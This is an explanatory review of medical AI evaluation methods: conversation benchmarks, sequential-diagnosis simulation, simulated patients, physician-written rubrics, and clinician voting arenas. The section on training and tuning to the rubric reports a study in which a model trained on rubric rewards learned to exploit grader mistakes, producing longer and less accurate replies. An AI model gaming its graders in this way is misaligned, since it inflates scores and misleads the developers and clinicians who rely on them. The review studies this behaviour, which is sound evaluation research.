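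*MedMT-Bench* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model keeps track of a long conversation. Its 400 dialogues average 22 rounds, and only the reply to the final message is scored. In one type of item, the user has discussed several patients and then asks how "he" should be treated. In another, the conversation history gives the frequency of diarrhoea as seven or eight times a day, but the last message says three or four, and the model should ask which is correct.

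GPT-5 with high reasoning effort did best of the 17 models, passing 59.75% of the items by human grading, while GPT-4o passed 31.5%. Yang and colleagues reduced about 13,000 synthetic dialogues to 400, deliberately keeping questions that several models had answered wrongly. The test is therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but its pass rates can't be used to estimate how often models fail in long consultations. The selection also puts any model used in it at a disadvantage.

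### Microsoft's diagnostic study

Choosing tests is a large part of diagnosis, and Microsoft built *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues) around it. The tested system gets a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. It can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case report and reveals only what the system requests. A second model rates the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. The benchmark also adds up the estimated price of the tests ordered.

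If the case report doesn't contain the result of a requested test, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic one. Saying that no result was available would reveal to the system that the patient's real doctors had never ordered the test, which is a hint that the test isn't important.

Microsoft's own entry, MAI-DxO, uses existing language models to simulate a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them, and weigh the expected value of each test against its cost. The preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) reports that MAI-DxO raised the accuracy of standard models by an average of 11 percentage points.

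The preprint used 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. MAI-DxO diagnosed 85.5% of them correctly, compared with an average of 20% for 21 experienced physicians. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the physicians had worked without textbooks or colleagues, which no doctor does in practice.

The final version, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 alongside Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), answers part of this objection. MAI-DxO now scored 83%. According to the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), doctors scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. The reference materials closed 14 points of a 61-point gap. On a separate set of emergency department cases, which are closer to ordinary hospital work, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors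 47%.

Another remaining objection is that the doctors were internists and general practitioners, while 박 cites TechCrunch's point that hospitals refer such difficult cases to specialists or teams. The study shows that MAI-DxO beats generalists working alone on rare diseases, but not that it beats those specialists or teams. This objection applies less to the emergency results, since generalists do see many such patients.

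These results are very different from those of MedRoundsQA, where residents easily beat the models. MAI-DxO is a stronger system than any model in that comparison, and the cases and doctors were different too. The tasks also differ in an important way, because the gatekeeper reads from a professional case report, so the system never has to get a clear story out of a worried or confused person.

By late 2026, the best systems had overtaken generalist doctors at choosing questions and tests in simulation. The scores don't include MAI-DxO's accuracy when it is given the complete case, so they don't show how much accuracy it still loses by having to ask for information. They also don't show how well it would do with an ordinary patient.

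### Faults of the simulated patient

A simulated patient can make a test too easy by revealing facts before the tested model asks about them. If the model says "tell me more" and the woman with chest pain immediately mentions her flight, her calf and her contraceptive pill, the model gets full credit without having asked about any of them.

In *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator*, Liao, Meng and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this by controlling what the patient program can see. Before each reply, one component classifies the doctor's message as one of ten actions. A second component retrieves only the part of the record that fits the action, and a third writes the reply. The patient answers a specific question with the matching fact, but asks the doctor to be more specific if the question is vague, such as "do you have any other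 problems?" If the doctor recommends a test that is in the record, the patient reports the result.

The team tested the simulator on 4,000 questions drawn from 50 hospital cases. They checked whether it answers fully, whether it says more than the doctor asked for, whether it reveals facts without a proper question, and whether it denies things that aren't in the record. Two further measures cover how it responds to vague and irrelevant messages.

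Their sample conversation shows that the problem is hard to eliminate. Few real patients are as articulate or obedient as the one in it. After the doctor recommends an ear examination and a scan, the patient first reports having no fever or fatigue, though the doctor had not just asked about either, and then describes an MRI in a radiologist's words, including the "cartilaginous segment of the external auditory canal". At the end, the patient promises to make an appointment, follow the prescribed dose strictly and keep the ear dry.

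Inventing facts is the opposite fault, and it is hard to prevent because no record covers every question. Liao and colleagues have the patient deny anything that isn't in the record. MedRoundsQA does the same for symptoms but has the patient say "I don't know" about other missing facts. Denial keeps the conversation going, but it gives the model medical evidence that the record doesn't support. If the chest-pain case had omitted the swollen calf by mistake, the patient would say that her legs were fine, and a careful model would have a reason to doubt the correct diagnosis.

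Mohamed and colleagues tested three language models as patients and chose DeepSeek-Chat, which followed these rules best overall. When they ran 100 cases with each patient model and GPT-4o as the doctor, accuracy varied by no more than 2 points. This suggests that the choice of patient model made little difference, but it doesn't show that the rules are sound, because all three models followed the same rules and any flaw in them would affect each model equally.

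Mohamed and colleagues varied their simulated patients' education, fluency, emotion and type of job. Accuracy was 7 to 8 points higher with the most educated patients than with the least educated. In one case of heart failure, a patient with little health knowledge talked about eating too much salt, and the model suggested a stomach problem. When a better-informed version of the same patient mentioned rapid weight gain and swelling, the model made the right diagnosis.

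The researchers describe this as changing only the style, with the medical facts held constant. The two patients had the same record, but in this example they volunteered different facts, so the gap reflects both how people speak and what they think is worth mentioning. The result is still worrying because real patients differ in both ways. It also depends on how a language model portrays a less educated person's speech, which may be a caricature.

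### Tests with real people

The best check on simulated patients is to replace them with people, as Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) did in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised Oxford study with 1,298 participants. Each participant read medical scenarios and had to work out what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever sources they liked.

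When the models received the scenarios directly, they identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5% of cases, as Mohamed and colleagues also note, and did no better than the control group.

Mohamed and colleagues see the same collapse in their own results, but the two studies measure different things. The model gives the final diagnosis in MedRoundsQA, whereas the participant gives it in the Oxford study. A participant may leave out a crucial symptom, or may not pick the right condition even when the model suggests it. A simulated consultation can reveal the first problem but not the second. Bean, Payne and colleagues also tried simulated users and found that the simulations didn't predict real users' failures.

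The study is limited by having participants act out written scenarios. Someone who is really in pain knows more about the pain and has a stronger reason to keep asking. All three models also date from 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer advice, but their higher exam scores are not evidence of that, since the older models already did very well when tested alone.

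Trials of current systems with real patients are only starting. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, points out that most studies in which models match or beat clinicians rely on simulated or written cases and don't establish safety in real care. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) similarly notes that the simulation used to test MAI-DxO didn't measure patient outcomes.

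Microsoft has arranged a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to test the system with real patients in the emergency department and the hospital. 박 reports that the study has begun, while EconoTimes describes it as planned. The study could show whether the system performs as well in a hospital as it did in the simulation, but it won't test people who consult a chatbot on their own, as the Oxford study did.

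## Scoring with physician-written rubrics

A grader can check a diagnosis against the case record, but many requests to a chatbot have no single right answer. A parent might ask whether a child's fever can wait until morning, or a doctor might want a discharge letter in plainer language. HealthBench therefore gives each conversation its own physician-written rubric, with both points and penalties. HealthBench Professional (2026) applies the same idea to clinicians' work.

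### The two HealthBench sets

| | HealthBench | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5,000 | 525 |
| Physicians who contributed | 262 | 190 |
| Users | Mostly patients | Clinicians |
| Criteria per conversation | About 10 | About 2 |
| OpenAI's grader | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 |

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) reuses both sets to test the rubrics themselves. In each set, the model writes the next reply in a stored conversation. The grader then decides whether the reply meets each criterion, one at a time.

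OpenAI selected the 525 conversations in the Professional set from 15,079 real conversations between physicians and a chatbot. According to *MDIA*, 236 of the 525 are requests for help with a patient's care, 147 are about medical research and 142 are writing tasks. In 191 of the 525, the physician was red-teaming, or deliberately trying to provoke a bad answer.

### From verdicts to a score

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Suppose a user reports a fever and stomach pain that has moved to the lower right, and the rubric has four criteria.

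| Criterion | Points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get emergency care today | +7 | Met |
| Asks whether the user could be pregnant | +5 | Not met |
| Explains that appendicitis is a possible cause | +3 | Met |
| Recommends a laxative | −6 | Met |

For a negative criterion, "met" means that the reply did the harmful thing. The score is the points earned divided by all the positive points available:

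$$s = \frac{7 + 3 - 6}{7 + 5 + 3} = \frac{4}{15} \approx 27\%.$$

Penalties don't count in the denominator, so a reply that only recommended the laxative would score −40%. More worryingly, a reply that met all four criteria would score 9/15, or 60%, although a laxative can rupture an inflamed appendix. A safe reply that only sent the user to hospital would score 47%.

HealthBench averages the scores of all conversations before clipping the average to between 0 and 1, so a reply that scores −40% pulls the average down. LiveMedBench clips the score of each case separately, so the same reply counts as zero and lowers the average no more than an empty reply would.

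### The length adjustment

Long replies tend to meet more criteria, simply because they mention more things. HealthBench Professional therefore adjusts the score for length:

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - 0.0000294 \times (\text{length} - 2{,}000),$$

with length in characters. A reply with a raw score of 0.60 and 4,400 characters loses 0.07 and ends up at about 0.53.

Taken literally, the formula also gives short replies a bonus. A 1,000-character reply gains 0.03, and an empty one would score 0.06. *MDIA* describes the adjustment as applying only to characters beyond 2,000, which would prevent this. But researchers have applied the literal version. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 38.6 to 41.2 after a similar adjustment, which can happen only if short replies gain credit.

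The length adjustment can change a ranking. With GPT-5 mini as the grader and reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 5 scored 67.9 on HealthBench Professional before the adjustment and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.4. After it, Claude scored 57.8 and GPT scored 59.1. These drops imply that Claude's replies averaged about 5,500 characters and GPT's about 3,100.

The length penalty still only weakly discourages long replies, because a rubric with two or three criteria gives each one a lot of weight. If a criterion is worth a third of the points, a model can write 11,000 extra characters to meet it before the penalty cancels the gain. The penalty mainly discourages padding that meets no criterion.

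Cutting text can also cost points. The developers of MDIA, a system built on Google's Gemini models, shortened its average reply from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score rose from 0.617 to 0.627. By the formula, the cut alone should have been worth 0.047. If the published scores include the adjustment, as the paper implies, the shorter replies lost almost 0.04 by meeting fewer criteria. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, the score fell from 0.677 to 0.659. (A footnote in the paper calls this a rise, but the table of versions shows a fall.)

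### Current scores and the physician baseline

These are the main published results on HealthBench Professional with GPT-5.4 as the grader, as of May 2026.

| Source of the replies | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.437 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.481 |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | 0.590 |
| MDIA | 0.627 |

A reply loses points for everything on the list that it leaves out, and a busy doctor answering a colleague's question leaves out a lot. The physicians' score of 0.437 therefore doesn't mean that more than half of what they wrote was wrong. On the Chinese benchmark *ClinConsensus*, physicians' replies similarly met only 34% of the criteria that other physicians had written. The models' lead shows that they cover more of the listed points, which may or may not help the patient.

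MDIA's lead of 3.7 points over ChatGPT for Clinicians is within the margin of error, which is about 4.5 points for MDIA's score alone. The lead is also smaller than the 6.3 points MDIA gained, from 0.522 to 0.585, when its developers gave it whole conversations instead of only the last message. They had also switched to a newer Gemini model, but that switch alone had lowered the score, so using whole conversations may add more than 6.3 points. OpenAI hasn't documented which method it used for ChatGPT for Clinicians.

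Farrow and colleagues tested models on a sample of 500 conversations from the original HealthBench. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.607, Kimi K3 scored 0.534, and OpenBioLLM-70B, an older medical model, scored 0.185.

### Errors that no criterion mentions

A reply can earn full marks and still contain a dangerous mistake if the rubric doesn't mention it. To find out how often this happens, Farrow and colleagues had o3 answer questions from LiveMedBench and both HealthBench sets. A second model then inserted one error of a chosen type and left the rest of the answer unchanged. In one case, an answer about a child's ear infection suggested acetaminophen or ibuprofen for the pain, and the altered version suggested aspirin, which can cause a rare but life-threatening illness in children. A grader scored the original and altered answers against the same rubric.

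| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

Most errors made no difference to the score. Because an error rarely improves an answer, the last column roughly shows how much the grader's verdicts vary by chance. On HealthBench Professional, the original answer scored higher only 3.3 percentage points more often than it scored lower, so the rubrics may have caught fewer than 7.0% of the errors.

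Twelve reviewers (five doctors, with the rest medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist) examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

The next table compares those judgments with how often the original scored higher, for eight of the 13 types of error.

| Inserted error | Reviewers who said it could change care | Original scored higher, HealthBench | Original scored higher, HealthBench Professional |
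|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when the patient needs care | 100% | 73% | 10% |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 61% | 14% |
| Treatment that is unsafe for this patient | 94% | 57% | 23% |
| Missing step or warning | 94% | 34% | 10% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31% | 12% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 20% | 4% |
| Wrong numerical threshold | 100% | 16% | 6% |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 19% | 5% |

Every reviewer thought the wrong doses and thresholds mattered, although they saw only nine pairs of each type. The rubrics missed most of these errors, probably because physicians write the criteria before the reply exists and can't include one for every number it might contain. A reply that tells a patient with chest pain to stay at home does lose points, because the physician will certainly have included a criterion for emergency care.

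A better grader wouldn't solve the problem of ties. When Farrow and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 regrade a set of HealthBench pairs, a tie was still the most common result. HealthBench Professional has more ties partly because two criteria leave much of the reply unexamined.

The study doesn't show how often models make such errors on their own. If a model almost never gets a dose wrong, this blind spot hardly affects its score. But the score isn't evidence that the model gets doses right.

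### Several demands in one criterion

Some criteria combine several demands. If a criterion gives six points for mentioning at least one of three warning signs, a reply that mentions one sign gets the same six points as a reply that mentions all three. If the criterion requires all three, a reply that mentions two gets nothing.

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split such criteria into equal parts and had the same grader score the same replies again. In the example, each warning sign would be worth two points. Splitting should lower scores for "at least one of" criteria and raise them for "all of" criteria. If the grader had only become stricter or more lenient, scores for both kinds would have moved in the same direction.

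The scores moved as predicted. On the HealthBench Professional conversations with an "at least one of" criterion, splitting cost Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 8.4 points when it graded its own replies and 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 graded them. Splitting "all of" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points on the conversations that had them. (The abstract gives 15.9 points as the largest shift, which seems to overlook this result.)

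Across the whole benchmark, the two effects partly cancel. Six models lost 1.7 to 2.9 points with one grader and 0.6 to 2.2 with another, and their ranking didn't change. On MentalHealthBench, a set of mental health conversations, splitting mostly raised scores because more than half of its "at least one of" criteria are penalties. A reply that did one of three harmful things received the full penalty before the split and a third of it afterwards.

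Dixit and Hosseini recommend splitting bundled demands into separate criteria, but they acknowledge that the original wording may be what the physician intended. If either of two antibiotics would cure an infection, "at least one of" is the right rule, and splitting the criterion would reward a reply for prescribing both. "All of" makes sense for stopping one drug and starting another if doing only one of these would be dangerous. Only a clinician who reads the criterion can tell which rule is appropriate.

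Bundling probably affects the comparison between models and physicians more than the ranking of models. A long reply is likely to mention several of the listed options, while a short one may mention just one and still get full credit. Splitting the bundled criteria would therefore probably lower physicians' scores more than models' and widen the models' lead, although Dixit and Hosseini didn't test this.

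They also asked five language models to look for flawed criteria, but the results were less convincing. The models flagged between 11.4% and 29.6% of the criteria as bundled, and the average kappa between pairs of models was at most 0.30 for each type of flaw. Recognising a badly written criterion seems to be much harder than applying it, since the same models agreed well on whether a reply met a criterion, with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88.

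### Training and tuning to the rubric

Developers also use rubric scores as rewards in training, so that a model learns to write replies that score well. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether such replies are really better. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on about 12,500 medical prompts with rubrics that language models had written. In one run GPT-4o-mini decided which criteria each reply met, and in another the stronger GPT-OSS-120B did. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked these decisions but did not influence the training.

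With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the model increasingly exploited the grader's mistakes. Early in training, all three panel members rejected 39% of the criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit. By the end, they rejected 65%. On HealthBench, which wasn't part of the training, the model's score peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the panel rejected only 15% to 21% of these criteria, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training, when it reached 0.316.

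Across all the runs, including some on science questions, 36% of the wrong credits were for compound criteria that the reply had only partly met. Compound criteria therefore cause grading errors even when it is right to require a reply to meet every part, because graders don't always enforce that requirement.

Even with the stronger grader, the preferred model depended on whether the rubrics were used. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it compared replies using the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it compared them without the rubrics. The three models also rated the replies from 1 to 7 on five qualities.

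| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The trained model wrote much longer replies, which contained more factual claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged this, since 90% of their weight was for including something and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. A model can therefore earn most of the points by mentioning everything the rubric might list.

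HealthBench may be somewhat harder to exploit than the training rubrics because it deducts points. About 76% of its weight rewards content, and 22% covers errors and things to avoid. But Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison on HealthBench, so penalties of this size don't seem to be enough to prevent it.

The evidence is limited partly because Qwen2.5-7B is small and old, and a stronger model might be better able to give replies that are both complete and accurate. The link between the rubrics' content and the longer replies is only a correlation. Language models also judged the comparisons that didn't use rubrics, and they have their own biases, including one about length. The panel's verdicts on single criteria matched those of human experts about as well as experts match each other, but that doesn't validate its overall preferences.

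A team can also fit a system to a rubric without training a model. The developers of MDIA found that 94% of the positive points it missed on HealthBench Professional were for specific facts from medical specialties. They then gave it extra knowledge in gastroenterology, ophthalmology and neurology, which they chose partly because those fields had the most points left to gain. They used the same 525 conversations to find the gaps and to measure the final score, so the system would probably score lower on new ones. *MDIA* attributes the gains to better system design, which probably does explain some of them.

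### Proposed repairs

Clinical guidelines contain many of the doses and thresholds that physicians leave out of their rubrics. GAPS, an automated benchmark that Xiuyuan Chen, Tao Sun and colleagues published in 2025, generates its criteria from them. This should help catch errors that contradict a guideline, but it should help less with an invented study or an unsupported extra diagnosis. Like answer keys, these criteria go out of date, and a guideline for one disease may be wrong for a patient who has several.

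An experiment by Farrow and colleagues shows roughly how well criteria based on a source can work. They used three kinds of rubric to score 490 pairs of answers to research questions, each pair containing one correct and one false answer. The first was a handwritten rubric with the same 12 general criteria for every answer, including accuracy. OpenRubrics generated about eight fairly general criteria per question. RubricHub generated about 29 specific ones, with access to the research abstract behind the correct answer. The table shows how often the correct answer scored higher, with ties counted as half.

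| Grader | General rubric | OpenRubrics | RubricHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 58% | 63% | 79% |
| Llama 3 70B | 65% | 66% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 67% | 83% |

Specific criteria helped the weaker graders most, because the criteria supplied the facts needed to judge an answer. GPT-4.1 graded little better with specific criteria than with the general rubric, and much worse with OpenRubrics, perhaps because those criteria seldom directly addressed whether the answer was true. Even with RubricHub's detailed criteria, GPT-4.1 scored the false answer higher in 19% of the hardest pairs.

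*ClinConsensus* addresses a different problem, which is that a percentage of criteria doesn't show how complete a reply needs to be in a particular country's medical practice. Physicians in China wrote or reviewed 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, some of them about local regulations. Other physicians then answered 285 of the cases and met 10.2 criteria on average. The benchmark uses 10 as its threshold, and a reply that meets $s$ criteria scores

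$$\frac{\max(0,\ s - 9)}{21}.$$

A reply that meets 9 criteria scores zero, one that meets 10 scores 5%, and one that meets 20 scores 52%. This prevents a model from getting credit for a few scattered points. But a reply as complete as the average physician's scores only 5%, so the score is not a percentage of adequate care.

Eleven models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria and scored between 17.8% and 32.9% by this formula. Most of the difference of about 20 points comes from the formula itself, although the paper describes it as a persistent coverage gap. A reply that meets half the criteria scores 29%, whichever criteria it meets. All the models met more criteria than the physicians had, even though the team had removed cases on which earlier models did well. The models' and physicians' results aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-5.1 graded the models' replies and physicians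 graded the physicians' replies.

All 30 criteria have equal weight, and unsafe advice carries no penalty. A reply that meets 20 of them and also recommends a lethal dose could still score 67%. The paper leaves weights and penalties to future work.

Zhao and colleagues set the score to zero after a safety-critical error, so good advice can't make up for dangerous advice. The reply that recommends a laxative for suspected appendicitis would score zero, whatever else it contained. But someone has to decide which errors are critical, and the grader has to notice them. If the rubric doesn't mention the dose, a hundredfold overdose still doesn't lower the score.

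Farrow and colleagues tried two ways to catch more errors. They first added a criterion for each type of error they had inserted. On a sample of HealthBench pairs, the grader then caught 91% of the invented evidence and 62% of the wrong treatments. But they had told the grader what kind of error to look for, and it often flagged real studies as invented, especially ones published after its training data ended.

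A model also split each answer into claims and searched the web for support. This test used 380 pairs of answers, each an original and a version with an inserted error, that the original rubric had scored the same. The search flagged the inserted error in about 78% of the pairs, including many wrong doses. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those flags were justified. If every flag set the score to zero, more than half of the original answers would get no points.

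## Head-to-head comparisons and votes

In a head-to-head comparison, a grader sees two models' answers to the same question, in random order and without the models' names, and picks the better answer or calls a tie. Nobody has to write a reference answer or a rubric, so clinicians can vote on whatever question they have that day. They can also vote against an answer because it gives a wrong dose, even if no rubric mentions it. The drawback is that each voter decides what "better" means.

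### From votes to ratings

The result of a head-to-head comparison depends on how researchers count ties. Suppose a model wins 40 of 100 comparisons, ties 40 and loses 20. Its win rate is 40% counting only outright wins, 60% counting each tie as half a win, and 67% excluding ties. Some papers report wins and ties together, which gives 80%. Others subtract losses from wins, which gives 20 percentage points.

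Win rates also depend on the opponents, since a mediocre model looks good if it mostly meets weak ones. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each model a rating $R$, chosen so that the ratings fit all the votes as well as possible. The chance that model A beats model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A 100-point lead therefore means an expected win rate of about 64%, a 200-point lead 76%, and a 400-point lead 91%.

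Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same formula but change after every vote:

$$R_A^{\text{new}} = R_A + K\,(S - P),$$

where $P$ is A's expected result from the formula above, $S$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the steps. With $K = 4$, a model that beats an equal gains 2 points, and one that beats an opponent rated 100 points higher gains 2.6. The order of the votes affects Elo ratings but not Bradley–Terry ratings.

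Both methods assume that each model has a single overall strength. If one model writes better letters and another makes better diagnoses, their ratings depend on how often voters ask for each task.

### HuatuoGPT against GPT-4

In the HuatuoGPT papers of 2023, GPT-4 and physicians judged the same pairs of models. Zhang and colleagues used 100 questions that people had typed into a search engine, about subjects from diagnosis to the cost of treatment. GPT-4 compared the two answers to each question, then scored each one. HuatuoGPT's answers averaged 7.06 and GPT-4's own averaged 8.26.

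HuatuoGPT's average score was 85% of GPT-4's, but physicians preferred its answers in only 10.5% of pairs. These results can both occur because a model that is slightly worse on nearly every question has an average score close to its rival's but loses most comparisons. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 10.5% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 370 Elo points.

HuatuoGPT's score also changed with its opponent. On the same 100 questions, GPT-4, acting as grader, scored it 8.68 against BenTsao, a weak Chinese medical model, 7.73 against ChatGPT, and 7.06 against GPT-4. A score from a paired comparison is therefore relative to the opponent, even if it looks absolute.

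For multi-turn comparisons, ChatGPT played the patient in a separate conversation with each model. The two conversations could diverge after the first reply, so a grader might be comparing a model that had been told about a symptom with one that hadn't. When ChatGPT was also one of the two models being compared, it played both patient and doctor in one of the conversations.

HuatuoGPT's 58% win rate against ChatGPT came from only 50 pairs of these conversations. The 95% interval runs from about 44% to 71%, so ChatGPT could easily have been the better model. Distinguishing a 58% win rate from an even split would take about 150 pairs. The interval also doesn't account for differences between physicians. Each physician judged only one pair of models, so the results against ChatGPT and GPT-4 came from different physicians, who may have had different preferences.

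### What the win-or-tie rate hides

Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with HuatuoGPT-II. They adjusted the test to focus on the information in an answer rather than on whether it sounded like a doctor. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, and four physicians also voted. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter version of HuatuoGPT-II with GPT-4 on single questions.

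| Result for HuatuoGPT-II | GPT-4 as grader | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 58% | 38% |
| Ties | 21% | 38% |
| Losses | 21% | 24% |
| Wins and ties together | 79% | 76% |
| Win rate, ties counted as half | 68.5% | 57% |
| Win difference | 37 points | 14 points |
| Equivalent rating gap | 135 | 49 |

Chen and colleagues emphasize the combined win-or-tie rate and describe the physicians and GPT-4 as agreeing. The rates were close, at 76% when physicians graded and 79% when GPT-4 did. But GPT-4 picked a winner in many pairs that the physicians considered equal, and the gap between the two models' win rates was more than twice as large in its votes as in theirs. The combined rate also makes both models look better because it counts every tie for each of them. Two identical models that always tied would each score 100%, and GPT-4, as the competing model, won or tied 62% of the time in the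 physicians' votes.

With 100 questions, the physicians' preference for HuatuoGPT-II is only weak evidence that it is the better model. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 38 wins to 24 losses would occur about one time in ten.

Here GPT-4 preferred HuatuoGPT-II's answers to its own, and more strongly than the physicians did. One possible reason is that the instructions asked for a reasonable diagnosis and reliable prescriptions with doses, which OpenAI's models of the time often declined to give. Another is that HuatuoGPT-II had learned from GPT-4's answers to 142,000 medical questions, so its style may have resembled GPT-4's. This one result doesn't show that model graders generally don't favour their own answers.

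The two papers also allow a rough check of the Bradley–Terry model. Physicians preferred HuatuoGPT-II to the original HuatuoGPT in 81% of single-question pairs, with 11% ties, which gives a lead of about 320 points. Since the original trailed GPT-4 by about 370, HuatuoGPT-II should trail GPT-4 by about 50 and win 43% of the time. Its actual rate was 57%. The difference could be due to sampling error, the new voters, the revised test or a different version of GPT-4.

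In the multi-turn test, ChatGPT played the patient, with instructions to keep asking questions and never end the conversation. Each model gave exactly two replies, so one that used its first reply to ask questions had only one left for advice. This format probably rewarded immediate answers more than a real consultation would.

### MedArena

On MedArena, a voting website for clinicians, voters ask their own questions, whereas researchers chose the questions in both HuatuoGPT studies. A clinician logs in with a US provider number or an account on Doximity, a professional network, and types a question. Two randomly chosen models answer, and the clinician votes for one of them, for a tie or for neither. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians on 12 models by 1 November 2025.

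These are the Bradley–Terry ratings of four of the ten models with enough votes to rank.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1128 | 1093 to 1173 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 1103 | 1074 to 1138 | 53% |
| o1 | 981 | 934 to 1033 | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 865 | 812 to 921 | 23% |

The formula predicts that Gemini would beat GPT-4o 54% of the time and Claude 82% of the time. The gap between Gemini and GPT-4o is too small to be meaningful. Both won more than half their comparisons, and none of the other eight models won more than 42%. Every outright win for one model is a loss for another, so with win rates this low, many votes must have been ties or "neither".

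The ranking is mostly of historical interest. Stanford HAI's *MedArena* (2025) reported more than 1,200 votes by late April 2025, so about three quarters of the votes came in the site's first two months. The site also leaves out specialised tools such as OpenEvidence, because they had no interface it could use to send them questions.

Small samples cause further problems. Gemini 1.5 Flash has a Bradley–Terry rating of 810, with an interval more than 350 points wide, but an Elo rating of 979 with a very narrow one. The Elo interval is probably narrow only because the model took part in few comparisons, which left its rating near the starting value of 1000. Wu and colleagues also name a leading model for each specialty. In neurology this is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 8 of 13 comparisons, so its true win rate could be anywhere from 36% to 82%.

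The voters are experienced (62% have held a licence for at least five years), but they are volunteers, and a minority cast many of the votes. Their questions cover much more of a doctor's work than an exam does. About a third ask for medical facts or evidence, another third concern treatment, and about a fifth describe a case. The rest include requests for insurance appeals, note templates and explanations for patients. About 20% of MedArena's conversations continue for several turns before the vote.

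People who ask their own questions can't always judge the answers. One clinician uploaded a microscope image and knew what it showed, so they could point out that a model had invented a feature. Another asked for the dose of propofol needed to intubate a patient. A doctor who doesn't know the dose can't tell which of two confident answers is right.

Many voters also don't seem to read both answers closely. The median winning answer had 4,386 characters and the median losing answer had 3,804, so a typical pair has about 1,300 words and takes about five minutes to read. The median time spent on a comparison was 55 seconds. Clinicians can start reading while the answers are still appearing, but many votes must be based on skimming or on a few details.

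### General models against clinical tools

*General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, a more recent comparison from NYU Langone Health, appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026. In this study, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.4% on MedQA. Besides exam and HealthBench questions, the researchers used 100 queries that NYU doctors had sent to the hospital's internal version of GPT. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that three physicians from a group of twelve graded each answer without knowing which system had written it.

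These physicians rated each answer on its own, from 1 to 4, for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, instead of choosing between two answers. Dennstädt gives the averages in *Medicine*, an article on the German news site heise.

| System | Type | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General model | 3.52 |
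| Google AI Overview | Search summary | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | Clinical tool | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Clinical tool | 3.17 |

The general models led overall, but the ratings for safety showed no statistically significant differences.

Both vendors objected. OpenEvidence argued that general models had seen the public benchmarks during training, but such exposure can't explain the results on NYU's private queries. The company also said that the NYU team had asked for access to its software to build a competing product, and published the study after OpenEvidence refused. Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests and that it stood by the results.

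OpenEvidence's complaint about the choice of queries is stronger. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the company objected that the researchers weren't transparent about how they selected the 100 queries. The researchers published the scoring instructions and some sample queries but not the full set, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

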